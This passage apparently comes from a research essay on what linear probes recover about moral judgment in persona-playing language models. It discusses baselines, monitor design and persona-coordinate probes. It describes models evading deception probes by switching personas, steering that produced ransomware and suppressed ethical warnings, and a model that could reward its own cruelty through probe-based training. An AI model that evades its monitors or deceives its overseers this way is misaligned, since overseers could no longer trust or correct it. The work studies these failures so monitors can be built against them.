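| Headmaster | 87 (21) | 51 (3) | 51 (4) |
| Author | 49 (2) | 51 (3) | 49 (3) |

The headmaster and the Assistant disagree on 50 of the items. The choices probe matches the headmaster on 42 of these with the headmaster prompt and on 8 without it. Guessing would match on about 25, usually between 18 and 32. The items and the probe are the same in both conditions, so the prompt shifts the probe's output towards the judgments of whichever persona is active.

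A text-only baseline can show whether the activations were needed for this result. The researcher gives the prompt and the item to a separate text encoder and trains a probe on its output with the same labels. If this baseline agrees with the headmaster on 58 items, compared with 87 for the choices probe, then the choices probe is using something that the encoder's output doesn't supply. If the baseline had scored 85, the result would be little evidence of how this model represents the headmaster's judgment.

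*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this check can matter. It studies methods in which one language model describes another's activations in words. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the text alone. The better of two methods that used activations also scored 64%. For another model, the text alone scored higher, 68% against 61%. Li and colleagues also reconstructed much of the original text from the activations. Linear probes are a different method, but their input contains the same kind of information about the text.

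In the preference experiments, the baseline text-encoder probe reversed its scores for true and false statements when a prompt told the model to lie, just as Gemma's preference vector did under lying personas. The probe did not reproduce the reversal on harmful requests under Kross. So a summary of the words could explain the first reversal but not the second.

The last step is to steer the model by adding the choices probe's direction. Suppose this changes the headmaster's verdict on 31 of the 50 items where he and the Assistant disagree, while adding a random direction of the same length changes 4. The probe would then track the current persona's judgment, and its direction would also influence it.

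The ratings probe is harder to interpret. It clearly doesn't follow the headmaster or the author. But on the 50 items where the annotators and the Assistant disagree, it matches the annotators on 24 and the Assistant on 26, a difference well within chance. Removing the headmaster prompt wouldn't separate the two, because neither one's verdicts depend on it. More items might only confirm that the split is about even.

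The size of the scores could help distinguish between explanations. If the probe gave confident scores on both sides, it might be matching the annotators' judgments on some subjects and the Assistant's on others, which the researcher could check. If the scores were all close to zero, the probe might be weighting the two judgments equally or detecting neither on these items. Steering wouldn't show which of these two was true, even if it changed the model's choices.

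### Who could own the values

Knowing whose moral judgment a probe recovers doesn't settle whether anything in the system has values. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, argue that role-play describes a chatbot's behaviour better than attributing mental states to it does. In the extreme version of this view, the characters have opinions in the way that people in a novel do, and nothing behind them approves or disapproves of anything. That would predict why Gemma's truth readings swung back and forth when it took alternate sides in an argument about consciousness. It fits less easily with Claude's coin flips, in which the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice.

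Marks and colleagues also hesitate to attribute goals to a language model, but they think it sensible to attribute them to its characters. In their persona selection model, the Assistant matters most because its traits largely determine what users see. They ask whether the Assistant is the system's "locus of agency", the part that has preferences about the future, reasons about consequences and acts to get what it prefers. Two reasons to think so are that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already had, and that reusing its ability to simulate people is probably easier than learning a new kind of agency. But they note that networks without pre-training have learned to play Go better than any human, so agency doesn't require a persona. Much heavier post-training might produce agency outside the Assistant.

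On this view, a conservative prompt changes the character but not the Assistant's values, so the probe result that matters is the one without a persona prompt. One difficulty for this view is how easily the character changes. *The Assistant Axis* found that the default Assistant lies near one extreme of the main dimension on which personas differ, within 3% of the full range, but is only loosely tied to that position. Training can also replace the Assistant altogether. After training gave Qwen a sadistic persona, a probe of the Assistant's preferences could no longer predict the model's choices.

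The opposing view is that a single agent produces all the personas. Marks and colleagues describe milder versions of this view than the alien shoggoth. A human-like actor might play the Assistant, either faithfully or with distortions that serve the actor's own goals, like someone playing Hamlet who makes the prince argue for higher pay for actors. Or the model might be telling a story about an assistant, possibly one in which a helpful character gradually becomes corrupt even though no character intends it.

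Gilg and colleagues found no preferences common to all the personas, which is evidence against an agent whose own preferences show in every role. It is much weaker evidence against a faithful actor, whose own preferences never affect the performance, or against a story that hasn't yet reached its turning point.

The coin flips seem to show that the Assistant's preferences affect more than its own lines, but Marks and colleagues show that several views can explain this. The model itself may have adopted the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way. The Assistant's traits may also leak into the other characters. If they leaked strongly, we would expect to find traces of the Assistant's preferences in every persona. Such traces didn't stand out in Gemma, although Claude may be different.

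A persona may also come to have values of its own. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it. Sturgeon and colleagues cite this distinction, and they compared Darwin's errors with other falsehoods to detect the difference. By that test, Llama mostly played Darwin without realising him. Gilg and colleagues add that things can go well or badly for something, in a morally important way, only if it has broadly consistent preferences. They think this makes personas better candidates for this than whole models.

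### When a reading counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, who had earlier argued that probes don't reliably identify beliefs, propose four standards a reading should meet before anyone calls it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These standards are difficult to apply to morality. Accuracy needs an answer key, and if the annotators' verdicts are the key, accuracy becomes agreement with the annotators. Coherence is easier to test. A probe that labels "it was wrong to take the plums" as true should label "it was fine to take the plums" as false. But the headmaster's judgments are coherent too, so coherence can't show whose judgment the probe recovers.

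Uniformity requires the same representation to work across different subjects, and the evidence for this is mixed. Probes could read Ministral's agreement with a user in every subject area, but the directions from different areas didn't align. Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that each tracked preferences on tasks like those used in training, and they don't claim that their preference vector is the only one.

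In the role-play study, Sturgeon and colleagues asked models questions whose answers depended on a false claim, such as one about the aether, and counted how often the model reasoned from the claim. Llama did so 34.5% of the time after persona fine-tuning, 70% after character training and 82% after training that caused emergent misalignment. This method would carry over to morality, where it could check whether a model that approves of taking the plums also concludes that the man owes his neighbour nothing. Researchers could use prompts to create that approval in one persona and not in another.

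Even with such tests, Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand. Their usage is in the spirit of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Nobody has yet applied all four tests to a moral reading. Some philosophers would say that moral judgments are closer to preferences than to beliefs, in which case use would matter more than accuracy.

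### What a monitor should read

Catching harmful behaviour and learning a model's values require different probes. A monitor should keep classifying theft as wrong even while the model plays a thief. A good human simulator would be ideal for this, because it predicts what people would condemn no matter who is speaking. But the same probe would be useless for auditing values, because it would give a reassuring result for any model that understands people well, even one that behaves badly.

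Kozlowski and colleagues warn that a monitor could miss a harmful statement if the model adopts a persona sympathetic to it, because the model may then represent the statement as beneficial. Marks and colleagues are more optimistic about probes because they expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as resentment or ambition, which a model should represent much as it does in human characters. Anthropic already monitors probes for traits such as deception when it audits models before release. The two positions are compatible because a probe for resentment detects a trait of the persona, and its result should depend less on whether the persona approves of resentment.

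Trait probes can miss a problem when a model switches to a persona that lacks the trait. Marks and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play someone who lies about them, or it might learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020. That persona wouldn't be lying, so a deception probe could detect nothing. Similarly, a model could give bad moral advice by switching to a persona who sincerely approves of it.

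A monitor should therefore also track which persona is active. The Assistant direction roughly measures this, and capping activations along it reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that the claims a model represents as factual can change during a conversation, so keeping the reading along this direction within its normal range is not enough.

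Users need to know when advice reflects the model's own side, and Pradhan and colleagues think models should say so. When Claude Sonnet 5 criticised only the user's position in the hypothetical framing, it stated a view as its own 42% of the time, while Muse never did. The alternative is to steer the model's side out of the reply. Pradhan and colleagues got the same result whether they used the true labels or the probe's predictions to choose which conversations to steer, and they see the probe-guided version as a potential early mitigation. When they steered every conversation, the effect overshot and the advice favoured the side the model had rejected.

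### Probes built in persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, propose a way to fix probes that work only on data like their training data. They start by having a model play characters chosen for a particular behaviour. For deception, they used eight deceivers (such as a spin doctor), seven honest characters (such as a whistleblower) and a default assistant. Each character answered ten questions under two versions of its instructions. Mahadik and Skapars averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character, then subtracted the average over all characters from each vector.

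The method takes the first three directions from a principal component analysis of these vectors, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and reduces the activations z for any new text to three numbers:

z·u₁, z·u₂, z·u₃

The probe is an ordinary logistic regression on those numbers. Because there are only three, it is much less able to learn the quirks of one dataset.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the first direction separated the honest characters from the deceivers and placed the default assistant near the honest ones. The researchers tested the method on five datasets about deception and five about sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. Probes in persona coordinates usually did better than ordinary probes when the training and test data came from different datasets, especially where ordinary probes had done badly. They sometimes did worse when both came from the same dataset. Results in an 8-billion-parameter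 Llama were broadly similar. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer from one behaviour to the other.

Mahadik and Skapars did not test moral judgments, and for a moral monitor the method might make matters worse. Persona coordinates record what kind of character is speaking, which shouldn't affect whether theft counts as wrong. A morality probe built from liberal and conservative characters would probably follow the persona even more closely than the probes in the political experiment did. That would suit somebody who wants to read the persona's judgment. Somebody who wants a stable reading could try the reverse and remove the persona directions before training:

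z′ = z − (z·u₁)u₁ − (z·u₂)u₂ − (z·u₃)u₃

This might not remove the reversals, because Kozlowski and colleagues found that a persona also changes how concepts relate to one another. It would be easy to test whether the new probe still classifies everyday actions correctly and whether its readings for contested actions still depend on the persona.

### Training a model towards its own idea of good

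A developer might use a probe's score as a training signal, hoping to strengthen values the model already has. If the probe follows the annotators, this is an indirect way of training on human ratings, with some extra error. If it follows the current persona, the model could raise its score by becoming a character who approves of whatever it does. Under Kross, Gemma's preference vector scored harmful replies above harmless ones, so training on that vector could reward cruelty once the model had become cruel.

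Steering gives some idea of what could go wrong even with the default Assistant. Gilg and colleagues raised Gemma's compliance with harmful prompts from 0% to 65% by steering it in the preferred direction, and its responses included working ransomware. In another test, a routine business request hid an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering on the words that described the problem suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise have given. When they steered the opposite way on the matching words in a harmless version, Gemma reported a nonexistent problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered on neutral words.

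Training might not have the same effects as steering, but these results suggest the vector represents how much Gemma favours something, not its reasons for disfavouring harm. Training a model to favour more things could weaken its objections. Since several directions track preferences, training on one could also leave the others unchanged.

Marks and colleagues recommend shaping the character more openly. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would respond that way. They would also train the model on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, and they describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new model of how an AI can be. With this approach, people plainly choose the values. A developer who trains on a probe's reading of the model's "own" values is also choosing values, because the reading depends on which persona was active and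 whose labels the probe was trained on.
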